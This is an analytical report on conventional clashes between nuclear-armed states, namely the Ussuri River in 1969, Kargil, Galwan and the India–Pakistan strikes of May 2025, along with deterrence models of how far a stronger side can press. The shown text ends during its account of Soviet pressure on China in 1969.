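# Direct conventional clashes between nuclear-armed states and how far the stronger side could press

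## The four clashes and the question they raise

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their regular forces have rarely fought one another. Four episodes make up most of the record: the Soviet–Chinese fighting on the Ussuri River in 1969, the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999, the hand-to-hand fight between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley in 2020, and four days of Indian and Pakistani strikes in May 2025. Each time, one state had conventional superiority, meaning stronger non-nuclear forces overall, but used only a small part of that power. These episodes bear on the old question of how much conventional superiority is worth when both sides can destroy each other's cities.

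Artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) may soon make this question matter in a new way. A state that reached AGI well before its rivals might use that lead to gain a larger conventional advantage than either side had in any of these four clashes, while its rivals still had their nuclear warheads.

### Deterrence, second strikes and the threshold

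Nuclear deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by threatening nuclear retaliation. It requires the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack on one's own arsenal, which strategists call second-strike capability. In the 1950s, many American planners believed that having more bombers and missiles than the opponent made the country safe. Albert Wohlstetter objected in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a single outdated bomb might destroy many modern aircraft and missiles before they left the ground.

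When both sides have it, they are mutually vulnerable. Kurita explains why Cold War strategists came to want this in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. If neither side can destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape a catastrophic reply, neither gains by shooting first, and neither has to shoot first for fear that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling had described that fear as perhaps the main incentive to start a total war.

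This kind of stability closes off one path to nuclear war, the hasty surprise attack, but it does not settle what a state would do if it were losing a conventional war. The point at which a state would use a nuclear weapon is its nuclear threshold. Nobody knows exactly where it lies, including the state's own leaders, who would be deciding in circumstances they have never faced. Governments do give some indication. Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, and The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* (2025) lists four developments that might lead it to do so: the conquest of a significant part of its territory, heavy military losses, the strangling of its economy, and the destabilization of its politics. None of the four is defined in numbers. China and India both declare a policy of no first use, which means they promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear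 attack, though India makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. An opponent still has to decide how far to believe such a promise.

Escalation is an increase in the area, targets, weapons or intensity of a fight. Two governments that both want to stay far from nuclear use can still approach it if each answers the other's last move with a slightly larger one. In principle, there is a limit to how much conventional force the stronger side can use before the risk of nuclear use outweighs the gain. Much of the disagreement among strategists is about how high that limit is.

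### The stability–instability paradox

The best-known attempt at an answer is the stability–instability paradox, the idea that the safer both sides feel from all-out nuclear war, the freer they are to fight smaller wars. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart made roughly this point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954. The usual citation is a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who observed that a more stable nuclear balance is often thought to make the balance at lower levels of violence less stable. Robert Jervis put the idea in general form in 1984, writing that to the extent that the balance is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war, it becomes less stable below that level. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes a hedge from Snyder's essay that later writers tend to drop: "but one could argue precisely the opposite."

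The hedge deserves more attention than it gets, because people now use the paradox to mean two different things.

Snyder was thinking of Europe, where Western planners assumed that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had the stronger conventional forces. In the early 1950s the United States could threaten to answer an invasion with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, the threat became hard to believe because carrying it out would have been suicidal. Nuclear weapons would then deter only nuclear attacks. Kurita's version of the logic is that conventional conflict then comes close to what it would be if neither side had the bomb, and the side with the stronger army is free to use it. On this reading, the stronger side could press a long way before nuclear weapons held it back.

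But the Warsaw Pact never attacked. This is weak evidence, since it is not clear that Moscow wanted to, but American officials widely believed that their nuclear forces were helping to prevent an invasion even under mutual vulnerability. Some Western strategists argued that even a slight chance of a conventional war becoming nuclear, against everybody's wishes, was enough to deter a conventional attack. Others doubted this and wanted either the ability to destroy most Soviet weapons before launch or a range of limited nuclear options, so that using nuclear weapons first would look less irrational. The argument was still unsettled when the Cold War ended.

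The other reading comes from South Asia. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, scholars invoked the paradox to explain why violence in Kashmir was continuing and even growing between two nuclear powers. But they saw Pakistan, the weaker side, as exploiting the nuclear stalemate. S. Paul Kapur pointed out that Snyder's logic cannot explain this. If nuclear escalation really were unlikely, India could answer any provocation with its larger army, and Pakistan would be foolish to provoke it. Pakistan's behavior makes sense only if a large conventional war might well turn nuclear, so that India hesitates to start one. This reading therefore attributes the violence to the danger of nuclear escalation, where Snyder attributed it to the low risk, and it implies that the stronger side cannot press very far.

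Kurita adds to Kapur's argument by explaining why conventional weakness makes a state's nuclear threat easier to believe. A state facing conquest has little left to lose, so it might rationally use nuclear weapons even while expecting a devastating reply. But the threat is hard to believe against a modest counterattack proportionate to the original offense, so a weak state that wants to change the status quo does better with infiltration, proxies and local probes than with open war. Critics fairly object to applying any of this to Pakistan, which was sponsoring low-level violence against India long before it had the bomb.

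The two readings differ on how likely a serious conventional war is to go nuclear. Conventional superiority is worth a lot if that probability is low, but little beyond defense and limited reprisals if it is high. The weaker state made the opening military move in two of the four clashes, which on a first check fits Kapur's argument better than Snyder's. China did so with an ambush in March 1969, and Pakistan by infiltrating across the Line of Control (the military line dividing Kashmir) in 1999.

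### What counts as a direct clash

A direct clash is fighting between the regular forces of two nuclear-armed states, not their allies or proxies. Such clashes are a small fraction of the fighting between states. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks arms and conflict, counted six interstate armed conflicts in 2025, and only the one between India and Pakistan had a nuclear-armed state on each side.

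Even with a definition, the count varies. *Risking Nuclear Escalation*, an Association of the United States Army monograph that predates the fighting of 2025, recognizes two cases, 1969 and 1999. Christopher Clary, in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), counts three "serious, deadly" cases by adding May 2025. Clary leaves out the 2020 border skirmishes at Galwan, although more than twenty soldiers died, because nobody used a firearm. Most of the dead were killed by blows, falls on steep ground, or cold. Excluding Galwan may be sensible in a study of war, but it removes one of the more useful cases for a study of restraint, which needs to explain why two armies with rifles and artillery close at hand fought with clubs and stones.

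Clary also notes a much smaller exchange of air strikes between India and Pakistan in 2019, the first time one nuclear state had used airpower on another's territory. It meets the definition too, but is best understood as a precursor to the 2025 clash.

Korea is the hardest case to classify. From November 1950 until the armistice of July 1953, Soviet air force regiments flew MiG-15 jets from bases in Manchuria against American aircraft. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so both states had nuclear weapons, and the pilots were regulars. To hide their involvement, Moscow put Chinese or North Korean markings on the jets and ordered the pilots to keep away from the front line and the sea, where the Americans might capture anyone who bailed out. Washington knew from radio intercepts who was flying but kept quiet, since publicity would have brought demands to retaliate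 against the Soviet Union itself. It also did not bomb the Manchurian bases. Soviet counts put the losses at more than 300 aircraft and over 100 pilots, far more than in any later air clash between nuclear-armed states.

Korea meets the definition of a direct clash, but it is a poor test of the question because the United States and the Soviet Union were not yet mutually vulnerable. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of bombs and no dependable way of dropping them on American cities. The same objection applies in part to 1969, when China's arsenal was small and short in range, so that case needs some care.

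Four cases, or five or six with Korea and 2019, are too few for statistical analysis. Kurita avoids generalizing from nuclear rivalries because they are few and differ greatly. The cases can still show which steps the stronger side was willing to take and which it avoided.

### The clashes side by side

Outside estimates of nuclear arsenals are approximate, especially for the earlier clashes. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* gives the Soviet Union 6,144 warheads in 1965 and 19,235 in 1975, and China 5 and 180. Simple interpolation gives roughly 10,000 Soviet warheads in 1969 and tens of Chinese ones. The same series gives India 38 and Pakistan 44 in 2005, so each probably had no more than a few dozen in 1999. For the year of the Galwan clash, SIPRI (2020) estimated 320 for China and 150 for India. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts India at 180 and Pakistan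 at 170 in January 2025, four months before they fought.

The death tolls are softer still, because each government has tended to report its own losses low and the enemy's high.

| Clash | Dates | Stronger overall | Stronger at the place of fighting | Warheads at the time | Deaths | Territory changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ussuri River: Soviet Union and China | March 1969, with further border clashes to August | Soviet Union | China in the first ambush; Soviet Union once it brought up artillery | Soviet Union around 10,000; China in the tens | Soviet Union about 60; China from a few dozen to several hundred | China kept control of the disputed island |
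| Kargil: India and Pakistan | May–July 1999 | India | Pakistan at first, from the heights; India later, in guns, aircraft and numbers | Probably a few dozen each at most | India a little over 500; Pakistan from about 450 to well over 1,000 | India regained nearly all the ground; the Line of Control stayed where it was |
| Galwan Valley: China and India | June 2020 | China | Disputed | China 320; India 150 | India 20; China 4 by its own count, up to about 40 by others | No agreed change; both sides pulled back from the site |
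| May 2025: India and Pakistan | 7–10 May 2025 | India | Close to even in the air at first; India by the last night | India 180; Pakistan 170 | Fewer than 200 on both sides together | None |

The two columns on strength often differ. A state can be much stronger overall and still be outmatched on a particular island or ridge, and in 1969 and 1999 the weaker state chose such a place. The nuclear balance does not follow the conventional one either. The Soviet Union had more than a hundred times as many warheads as China, whereas India and Pakistan had nearly equal nuclear arsenals despite their very unequal armies.

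The arsenals have grown since. For January 2026, Kristensen and Korda estimate about 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 620 for China, 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. They also think India may have begun to occasionally put about a dozen warheads on a submarine. Warheads hidden at sea are much harder to destroy in a first strike than warheads in a depot, so even this small number matters for second-strike capability.

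### Four ways to hold back

Saying that a state "showed restraint" is too vague for comparing these cases, because a state can limit where it fights, what it attacks, which weapons it uses and how long it fights. It can also tighten one of these limits while loosening another.

The most visible limits that governments have set are territorial. At Kargil, India used its air force heavily but kept it on the Indian side of the Line of Control, as The Caravan notes. In May 2025 Indian missiles reached deep into Pakistan, but the Stimson Center found no evidence that a piloted aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace, and neither army tried to seize ground for good. Neither clash was simply more limited than the other, because Kargil was a ground war of many weeks in a narrow strip of mountains, while May 2025 was a few days of stand-off strikes (attacks launched from outside the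 opponent's territory and airspace) over a very wide area.

AUSA's monograph concludes from the 1969 and 1999 clashes that horizontal escalation, or spreading a fight to new places, is considerably more destabilizing than intensifying it where it is. The 2025 strikes fit that view poorly, because India sharply widened the area of fighting and the conflict still ended within days. But they may show only that the danger of spreading a fight depends on what is in the new area.

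The choice of targets shows that danger most clearly. India's first strikes in May 2025 hit sites it linked to terrorist groups and avoided Pakistani military installations, but three nights later it struck air bases. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) judges that some of the bases India attacked probably have nuclear-related roles, but adds that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. An attacker may see such a base as an ordinary military target, while the defender sees the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

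Limits on weapons varied from clash to clash. Soldiers fought with clubs at Galwan, while the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan included cruise missiles and conventionally armed ballistic missiles for the first time. When a missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, the other side cannot tell which is coming until it lands.

Duration is the hardest limit to interpret. A clash may be short because both governments intended it to be, because outsiders intervened, or because one side had nothing useful left to do. On 9 May 2025, before the heaviest night of strikes, the American vice president called India's prime minister to warn of a high probability of "dramatic escalation" over the weekend. The shooting stopped the next day, so it is unknown whether the other three limits would have held through a second week.

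## How the risk of nuclear war limits the force worth using

A nuclear threat over an island or a mountain ridge is hard to believe when the opponent has a second-strike capability. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Peter Schram (2025) goes further and says that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike at such an opponent unless its own existence were in danger. If deliberate strikes were the only nuclear danger, the stronger side in a limited war could ignore the other side's warheads as long as it didn't threaten the enemy state's existence.

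### The threat that leaves something to chance

Thomas Schelling offered a way around the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war, rather than threaten to start one on purpose.

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts how Schelling later illustrated this with two mountaineers, roped together and arguing at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But either can credibly threaten a small chance of death by moving closer to the edge, and the one less willing to risk an accidental fall will give in first. Another History News Network article describes this as using probability to "divide a seemingly indivisible threat".

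Conventional war between nuclear powers creates a risk of nuclear war even if neither side wants one. Schram lists several ways this could happen. An early-warning system might malfunction, and a government already at war is more likely to mistake the false alarm for a real attack. Soldiers might misread a map or exceed their orders, and turn a minor dispute into one that looks like a fight for survival. One side might bomb its enemy's communications to win the conventional battle and unintentionally weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small initial probability of attack might grow as each side worries about what the other fears.

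An attacker has to weigh some risk of nuclear war against what it could gain by fighting, even if it is sure that the enemy's leaders would never choose nuclear war.

The defender faces the same risk, however, and it is not obvious which side will be restrained by it. The traditional answer is that the more resolved side, the one more willing to risk war, prevails. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, give a small numerical example. A defender can take a mild step, which secures 40 percent of whatever is in dispute at a 5 percent risk of war, or a bold step, which secures 75 percent at a 20 percent risk. If the whole prize is worth 1, a defender that values war at −2 does better with the mild step (0.28 against 0.20), but one that values war at −1 does better with the bold step (0.40 against 0.33). They prove that across the whole class of such games, however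 the bargaining goes, the more resolved side takes bigger risks and on average gets more.

Oddly, this account gives military strength almost no role. Kenkel and Schram point to Western arms for Ukraine. Those deliveries carry some risk of a wider war, but Western governments sent them because the weapons affect what happens on the battlefield, not in the hope that Russia would lose its nerve.

### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

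The political scientist Robert Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, brought battlefield strength back into the analysis of nuclear brinkmanship. His central idea is that using more power improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of escalation.

The model has a challenger, who wants to change the status quo, and a defender, whose resolve the challenger does not know. The challenger moves first and decides how much military power to use. The defender then decides how much nuclear risk to create, within a range that depends on the challenger's choice. After seeing the level of risk, the challenger either backs down or stands firm. If it stands firm, the defender can still back down. If neither backs down, both run the risk, and if they escape nuclear disaster, the balance of forces decides the outcome.

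Powell works out each side's best strategy in his online appendix. The challenger would rather quit than go on if the risk reaches a certain level. A defender gains nothing by raising the risk above the minimum but short of that level, because the challenger would stand firm anyway and both sides would be in more danger. An irresolute defender therefore keeps the risk at the minimum, while a resolute one raises it exactly to the challenger's limit, at which point the challenger sometimes backs down. But if the challenger has used little enough force, the defender cannot raise the risk that high, so the challenger has a reason to hold back some of its strength.

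Powell's main result is therefore that the more likely the defender is to be the more resolved side, the less power the challenger uses. Powell also finds that when extra power adds more risk, fighting at high levels of violence becomes less likely and fighting at low levels more likely, which is a formal version of the stability–instability paradox.

Some of Powell's assumptions are strong. Schram notes in an appendix that the defender in Powell's model can set the level of nuclear risk directly, publicly and believably, without changing its odds in the conventional war. The closest real equivalent might be raising the alert level of its nuclear forces. But a defender would have a strong incentive to bluff about this, and many real ways of raising the risk, such as putting troops in the attacker's path, also affect who wins. Powell also assumes that more force always means more risk.

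### An illustrative calculation

A much simpler version shows what the trade-off implies for a state with conventional superiority. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured their real equivalents. Suppose an attacker can choose among four levels of force, from a border skirmish at level 1 to a full invasion at level 4. Its payoff is

wV − rD

where w is its chance of winning, V the value of the prize, r the risk of nuclear war and D what a nuclear war would cost it. Let V be 100 and D be 10,000, so that nuclear war is a hundred times as bad as the prize is good. Doing nothing pays 0. Unlike in Powell's model, the defender makes no choices here, and its reactions appear only through w and r.

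The table gives w, r and the payoff for an original case and three variations, with the best payoff in each column in bold.

| Level of force | Original case | (a) Greater superiority | (b) Greater superiority, desperate loser | (c) Original forces, damage limited to D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w 0.3, r 0.0001: 29 | w 0.5, r 0.0001: 49 | w 0.5, r 0.0001: **49** | w 0.3, r 0.0001: 29.9 |
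| 2 | w 0.5, r 0.001: **40** | w 0.8, r 0.001: **70** | w 0.8, r 0.004: 40 | w 0.5, r 0.001: 49 |
| 3 | w 0.7, r 0.005: 20 | w 0.9, r 0.005: 40 | w 0.9, r 0.02: −110 | w 0.7, r 0.005: **65** |
| 4 | w 0.8, r 0.03: −220 | w 0.95, r 0.03: −205 | w 0.95, r 0.1: −905 | w 0.8, r 0.03: 50 |

In the original case the attacker should stop at level 2, which is the ceiling on the force worth using. At these values, each additional 0.01 percentage points of nuclear risk is worth taking only if it raises the chance of winning by at least one percentage point. Going from level 1 to level 2 raises that chance by 20 points, and a rise of 9 would be enough to justify the added risk. Going on to level 3 raises it by another 20 points, but the added risk would require a rise of 40.

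Level 3 still beats doing nothing, by 20 to 0, so an attacker that could not fight at level 2 would rationally choose the more dangerous option. Having options for using limited force can therefore make a strong state safer as well as more effective. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary successfully only if it has a conventional operation that can succeed within the escalation thresholds the challenger wants to respect.

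In variation (a), the attacker becomes much stronger and nothing else changes. Its payoff rises from 40 to 70, but it still stops at level 2. Level 3 is less attractive than before because the attacker already wins 80 percent of the time and has less left to gain. Level 3 would become the best choice only if its nuclear risk fell from 0.005 to below 0.002.

In variation (b), the losing side also grows more desperate as its position gets worse. The attacker now does best at level 1. It is still somewhat better off than in the original case, with 49 instead of 40, but it uses less force than it did when it was weaker.

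Is (b) more realistic than (a)? I would expect so for any large war, though the report's evidence on this comes later.

 

*Against the Great Powers (2018)* gives one reason to limit force: the more aggressive or menacing a state's behavior seems, the more nuclear risk the other side will accept to resist it. Pakistan's stated conditions for nuclear use also suggest limiting force, because they include loss of territory and heavy military losses, both of which a successful conventional attack produces.

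Variation (c) returns to the original forces but lets the attacker reduce the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, for example through missile defense or by destroying enemy warheads before launch. Level 3 is then best, at 65. Superiority therefore raises the ceiling on force only if it brings gains without adding risk or reduces the damage from retaliation. Better odds in battle are valuable, but they do not alone justify using more force.

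Damage limitation has to be substantial to change how much force the attacker uses. The attacker moves up to level 3 only once D falls below 5,000, and to level 4 only below 400, which would mean preventing more than 96 percent of the damage. Partial protection can even increase the nuclear damage it faces on average. If D falls to 4,000, the attacker moves up to level 3, where its expected loss from nuclear war is 20 (0.005 × 4,000), compared with 10 at level 2 without protection. Powell (2003) similarly concluded that American national missile defense would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action but, unless it was extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the country.

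Variation (c) is also optimistic in assuming that r stays fixed. An opponent that sees its retaliatory force becoming useless may decide to act while it still can, which would move the risks toward those in (b).

### When more force might mean less risk

Schram argues that the risk of nuclear war depends on how long the fighting lasts, so using more force does not always increase it. Each additional day is another opportunity for a false alarm or a misjudged raid, and a lopsided war tends to end sooner than one between evenly matched armies.

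In Schram's model a war can end in a nuclear exchange, which happens at a constant rate n, or conventionally, at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning. The second rate is lowest when p is one half and rises steeply as either side becomes dominant. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is then

np(1 − p) / (α + np(1 − p))

With the values behind one of Schram's graphs (n = 0.04 and α = 0.1), this comes to about 9 percent in an even fight and 3.5 percent when one side has a nine-in-ten chance of winning. The shape of the curve matters more than these values, which are also illustrative. In the original case, level 4 would become the best choice if a quick victory brought its risk down from 0.03 to below 0.004.

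Schram's main historical example is Hungary in 1956, where 30,000 Soviet troops crushed a revolution in eight days. Khrushchev later suggested that the Americans might not have had time to intervene. The other is India's decision in 2019 to end the autonomy of the part of Kashmir it governs, backed by at least 40,000 additional soldiers and police. Pakistan protested but did not fight. Neither example is a direct clash, and in both the stronger state acted on ground it already dominated. They support the idea that overwhelming force can discourage a challenge more than the idea that it makes a war between nuclear powers safer.

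The model also excludes deliberate nuclear use, because it covers only disputes in which neither side's existence is at stake. It therefore leaves out the most worrying case, in which a rapid defeat itself drives the loser to use nuclear weapons. Schram's argument seems strongest for a quick operation with a small and visible objective, while Powell's seems strongest for a campaign that might end in the collapse of the enemy's army or government.

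### Unknown risks and unequal stakes

An obvious objection is that leaders do not know r. Kapur (2005) notes in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the probability of escalation is a perception held by decision-makers, which can change over time, rather than an objective fact. The calculation is sensitive to errors in estimating r. An attacker that underestimates every risk by just over half will choose level 3 when it should have stopped at level 2.

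Defenders of the model can reply that leaders need only act on some belief about the risk, and that uncertainty is often a reason for caution. Suppose an attacker thinks the risk at level 2 is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average is about 0.005, which brings the payoff at level 2 down to roughly zero and makes level 1 the better choice. Some statistical evidence also suggests that governments respond to nuclear risk. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found that several measures of a stable nuclear balance were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. Even so, the model can show which changes would raise or lower the ceiling, but not where the ceiling is.

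No direct clash has ever led to nuclear use, but there have been too few clashes to show that r is close to zero. If each of six clashes had carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all six would still have been 53 percent.

Leaders may also not weigh risks as the formula requires. Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that emotions bring chance into a crisis in ways that rational models do not predict, and that people differ in their tolerance for risk and in their self-control. One could treat this as another source of r, but it is harder to account for if the same fear or anger that raises the risk also makes a leader stop caring about it.

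The two sides' stakes are seldom equal. In the original case, an attacker that valued the prize at more than 200 would go to level 3. Powell's full model allows for differences in resolve, but Kenkel and Schram show that the effect of these differences can reverse once limited military action brings losses of its own. In their second example, the less resolved defender would lose almost as much from the mild response as from the strong one, so it chooses the strong one and accepts a 20 percent risk of war. The more resolved defender would lose little from the mild response and accepts only a 5 percent risk.

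Schram adds that nuclear risk does not always favor the defender. When both sides care a lot about what is in dispute, more risk makes the attacker easier to deter. When neither cares much, the defender may instead decide that fighting is not worth it, and the attacker can take what it wants unopposed.

Finally, the weaker side can manipulate the risk by dispersing its warheads, delegating authority to launch them or placing them near the front. Each of these would move an attacker from (a) toward (b). This is an objection to the simplified calculation more than to Powell, whose defender manipulates the risk in this way. The weaker side has to live with the same risk, though, and its threat to lose control is effective only to the extent that the attacker believes control might be lost.

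## The Ussuri River clashes of 1969

Zhenbao, which Russians call Damansky, is a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. It is useful for logging and drying fishing nets, and is often under water when the river is high. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought two battles over it. Of the four clashes, this one had by far the most lopsided nuclear balance.

The 1860 Treaty of Peking made the Ussuri part of the boundary between Russia and China, but the two governments disagreed about where in the river the line ran. China put it along the main channel, which left Zhenbao on the Chinese side. The Soviet Union put it along the Chinese bank, which gave every island to Moscow. The two sides nearly settled the dispute in 1964, according to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a Center for Naval Analyses study that draws on Chinese and Russian sources. Soviet negotiators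 accepted the main channel, which would have given China about 400 islands, including Zhenbao, but Moscow refused to sign until the two sides had also agreed on who owned the islands near Khabarovsk. Then in July Mao Zedong complained to Japanese visitors about the much larger territories Russia had taken in the previous century, and the Soviet delegation went home.

The Soviet Union fought China in 1969 for an island it had been prepared to give up five years earlier. By 1969 the two communist governments were open enemies, and their hostility had led to conflict along the border.

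### The balance on the border

The Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the border in 1965, only two of them ready for combat. By 1969 it had between 27 and 34, about half of them ready, with 270,000 to 290,000 men. From 1967 it also stationed nuclear missiles there with a range of 500 miles. The CIA estimated that China had about 59 divisions in the area, but they were lightly armed and had few vehicles. The Soviet forces had far more tanks, artillery and aircraft.

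Gerson treats this as a rough balance of Chinese numbers against Soviet equipment, but Goldstein, in *Return to Zhenbao Island*, argues that China had the local advantage in everything but nuclear weapons. He uses a different count, 47 Chinese divisions to 22 Soviet ones, and notes that Chinese divisions were larger and had shorter supply lines. Two former Soviet military intelligence officers told him that their side felt insecure on this border until the build-up of the 1970s. Counting divisions is a crude measure, as Goldstein admits. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within China, had also damaged the Chinese army's training and discipline. Still, it is doubtful that the Soviet Union had overall conventional superiority in the one region where it would have had to fight a long war with China.

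The Soviet Union was clearly the stronger nuclear power. China had tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. The CIA estimated that it had a handful of bombers and fewer than ten DF-2 missiles, which were liquid-fuelled and could not reach Moscow. Gerson judges that a capable opponent could have destroyed all of these before China used them, and most Soviet military specialists thought so too. Mao told an Australian communist in November 1968 that China was in a sense still a non-nuclear power and would have to fight any war with conventional weapons.

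The US State Department and the CIA both thought that Moscow could not count on destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon. China lacked a dependable second-strike capability, but a Soviet strike might still have missed a missile or a bomber.

### An ambush, a battle and a second ambush

Planning for the attack began more than a year earlier. On 5 January 1968 a skirmish on Qiliqin Island, north of Zhenbao, killed four Chinese, the first deaths in a long series of brawls with fists, clubs and fire hoses. China's Central Military Commission told commanders to prepare a counter-attack for a politically favourable moment, but Soviet patrols then became less frequent and the opportunity passed. Nine incidents occurred on or around Zhenbao the following winter, and in one of them Soviet guards fired warning shots. On 19 February 1969 the General Staff and the foreign ministry approved a new plan,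 which Mao also authorized.

The Chinese bank was about 100 metres from the island and high enough to overlook it, while the Soviet bank was about 400 metres away. The orders were to strike suddenly, avoid getting drawn into a longer fight, and bring back photographs or captured weapons as proof.

The night before 2 March, about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed to the island, dug foxholes and laid a telephone line. Around eleven in the morning, another 20 or 30 marched across the ice in full view, shouting Maoist slogans. Senior Lieutenant Ivan Strelnikov led a group of Soviet border guards out to order them off, as the guards had often done before. The front row of Chinese, who appeared unarmed, scattered, and the men behind them opened fire. They killed Strelnikov and six others at once, and the hidden troops joined in. Soviet reinforcements forced the Chinese back to their own bank after nearly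 two hours. Moscow reported 31 dead and 14 wounded. Chinese losses that day are still unknown.

Each government accused the other of shooting first, and Western writers disagreed for decades about which one had. In 2000 Goldstein interviewed specialists in Moscow and Beijing and found that those in both cities generally agreed that China had planned and carried out an ambush. The Chinese testimony is more persuasive because historians in Beijing had nothing to gain by contradicting the official account.

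The battle of 15 March was much larger. It is less certain who started it, but most scholars and a CIA assessment point to the Soviet Union. Over nine hours the Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds and flew 36 sorties against some 2,000 Chinese troops. They also used the Grad, a truck-mounted launcher with 40 rocket tubes, in combat for the first time. Russian sources disagree on whether the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, approved its use or a commander at the border acted alone. Even with this firepower, the Soviets did not secure the island, and they lost a secret T-62 tank that China later displayed in a Beijing museum.

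Casualty figures for 15 March are very unreliable. Gerson notes that the American scholar Thomas Robinson published one estimate of 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties and a later one of 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese, so the two disagree even about which side lost more.

After the battle, Moscow put its nuclear rocket forces in the Far East on alert until 20 March. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting, and the spring was fairly quiet. Smaller clashes resumed in the summer. China reported that one in June killed a herdswoman, and Moscow reported that one in July killed a Soviet river worker.

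On 13 August the Soviets staged their own ambush at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, far to the west. Troops with tanks, armoured carriers and two helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers. Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, noticed on a map that the fighting had taken place a few miles from a Soviet railhead and several hundred miles from any Chinese one. Each side had now chosen to fight where the other could not easily bring up reinforcements. Xinjiang was also home to China's main nuclear facilities, which made a Soviet success there more alarming than its size would suggest.

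### Why China struck first

The usual explanation is that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by hurting it. He had watched the Soviet build-up on the border and, in August 1968, the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which Brezhnev justified by claiming a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Gerson accepts this explanation and sees the ambush as a limited, one-time action meant to show that China would fight. Premier Zhou Enlai told the regional commander that the fighting was a local border war that China did not want to expand.

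Goldstein rejects most of this. He argues that the invasion of Czechoslovakia changed little, because Moscow had been intervening in Eastern Europe since the 1950s, and that the build-up had not yet given the Soviet army an advantage on the Chinese border. He thinks Mao's motive was mainly domestic. The Cultural Revolution had torn the country apart, a Communist Party congress was due in April, and an outside enemy would help unite people on Mao's terms. The Chinese historian Yang Kuisong reached a similar conclusion and found that Mao had spoken of letting the Soviets come in because it would help with mobilization.

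Gerson, following the political scientist Taylor Fravel, replies that a leader looking for a distraction would have acted sooner, because the turmoil had been going on for years and was past its worst by March 1969. But the historian Li Danhui told Goldstein that Chinese troops had set out to provoke a fight at least twice before, and that the Soviets had backed away.

The dates also suggest that the invasion of Czechoslovakia was not a major motive. China's first order to prepare an attack came in January 1968, seven months before the invasion and directly after Soviet guards had killed Chinese people on Qiliqin. Revenge for those deaths and a wish to stop the patrols would explain the plan. The party congress may help explain why Mao approved it when he did.

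Nuclear weapons play no role in the decision in any of these explanations. Gerson finds that China's leaders were neither emboldened by their own arsenal nor made more cautious by the Soviet one. This fits neither version of the stability–instability paradox, since both assume that a government considers the nuclear balance before starting a small war. The Soviets seem to have assumed that China had considered it. Soviet leaders worried that if the Chinese were willing to attack a country with such overwhelming power, it was impossible to predict what they might do next.

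### Soviet pressure from March to August

Moscow combined offers of talks with threats. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on a direct line left over from the alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect the call. Moscow formally proposed talks on 29 March and 11 April. China replied on 14 April that it would answer in time and that the Soviets should calm down.

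Soviet leaders never made a nuclear threat in their own words, but hinted at one through newspapers and radio. Just after the battle of 15 March, Soviet radio told listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads almost any distance, and that China had no such rockets and only outdated aircraft. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow called the reports a false rumour. It kept making such hints and denying them all year.

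Soviet pressure had little effect at first. Zhou wrote to Mao on 3 April that the Soviets were putting on an empty show of strength. On 24 May China said it was ready to negotiate, but only if Moscow first admitted that the old border treaties were unequal and that the tsars had imposed them. Moscow had refused to do so in 1964 because the admission would weaken its legal claim if the talks failed.

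The threats became more specific over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. In August the Soviet government announced that a former deputy commander of its nuclear rocket forces would command the Far Eastern Military District. Soviet officials also asked foreign communist parties, including those of Australia, Finland and Italy, how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

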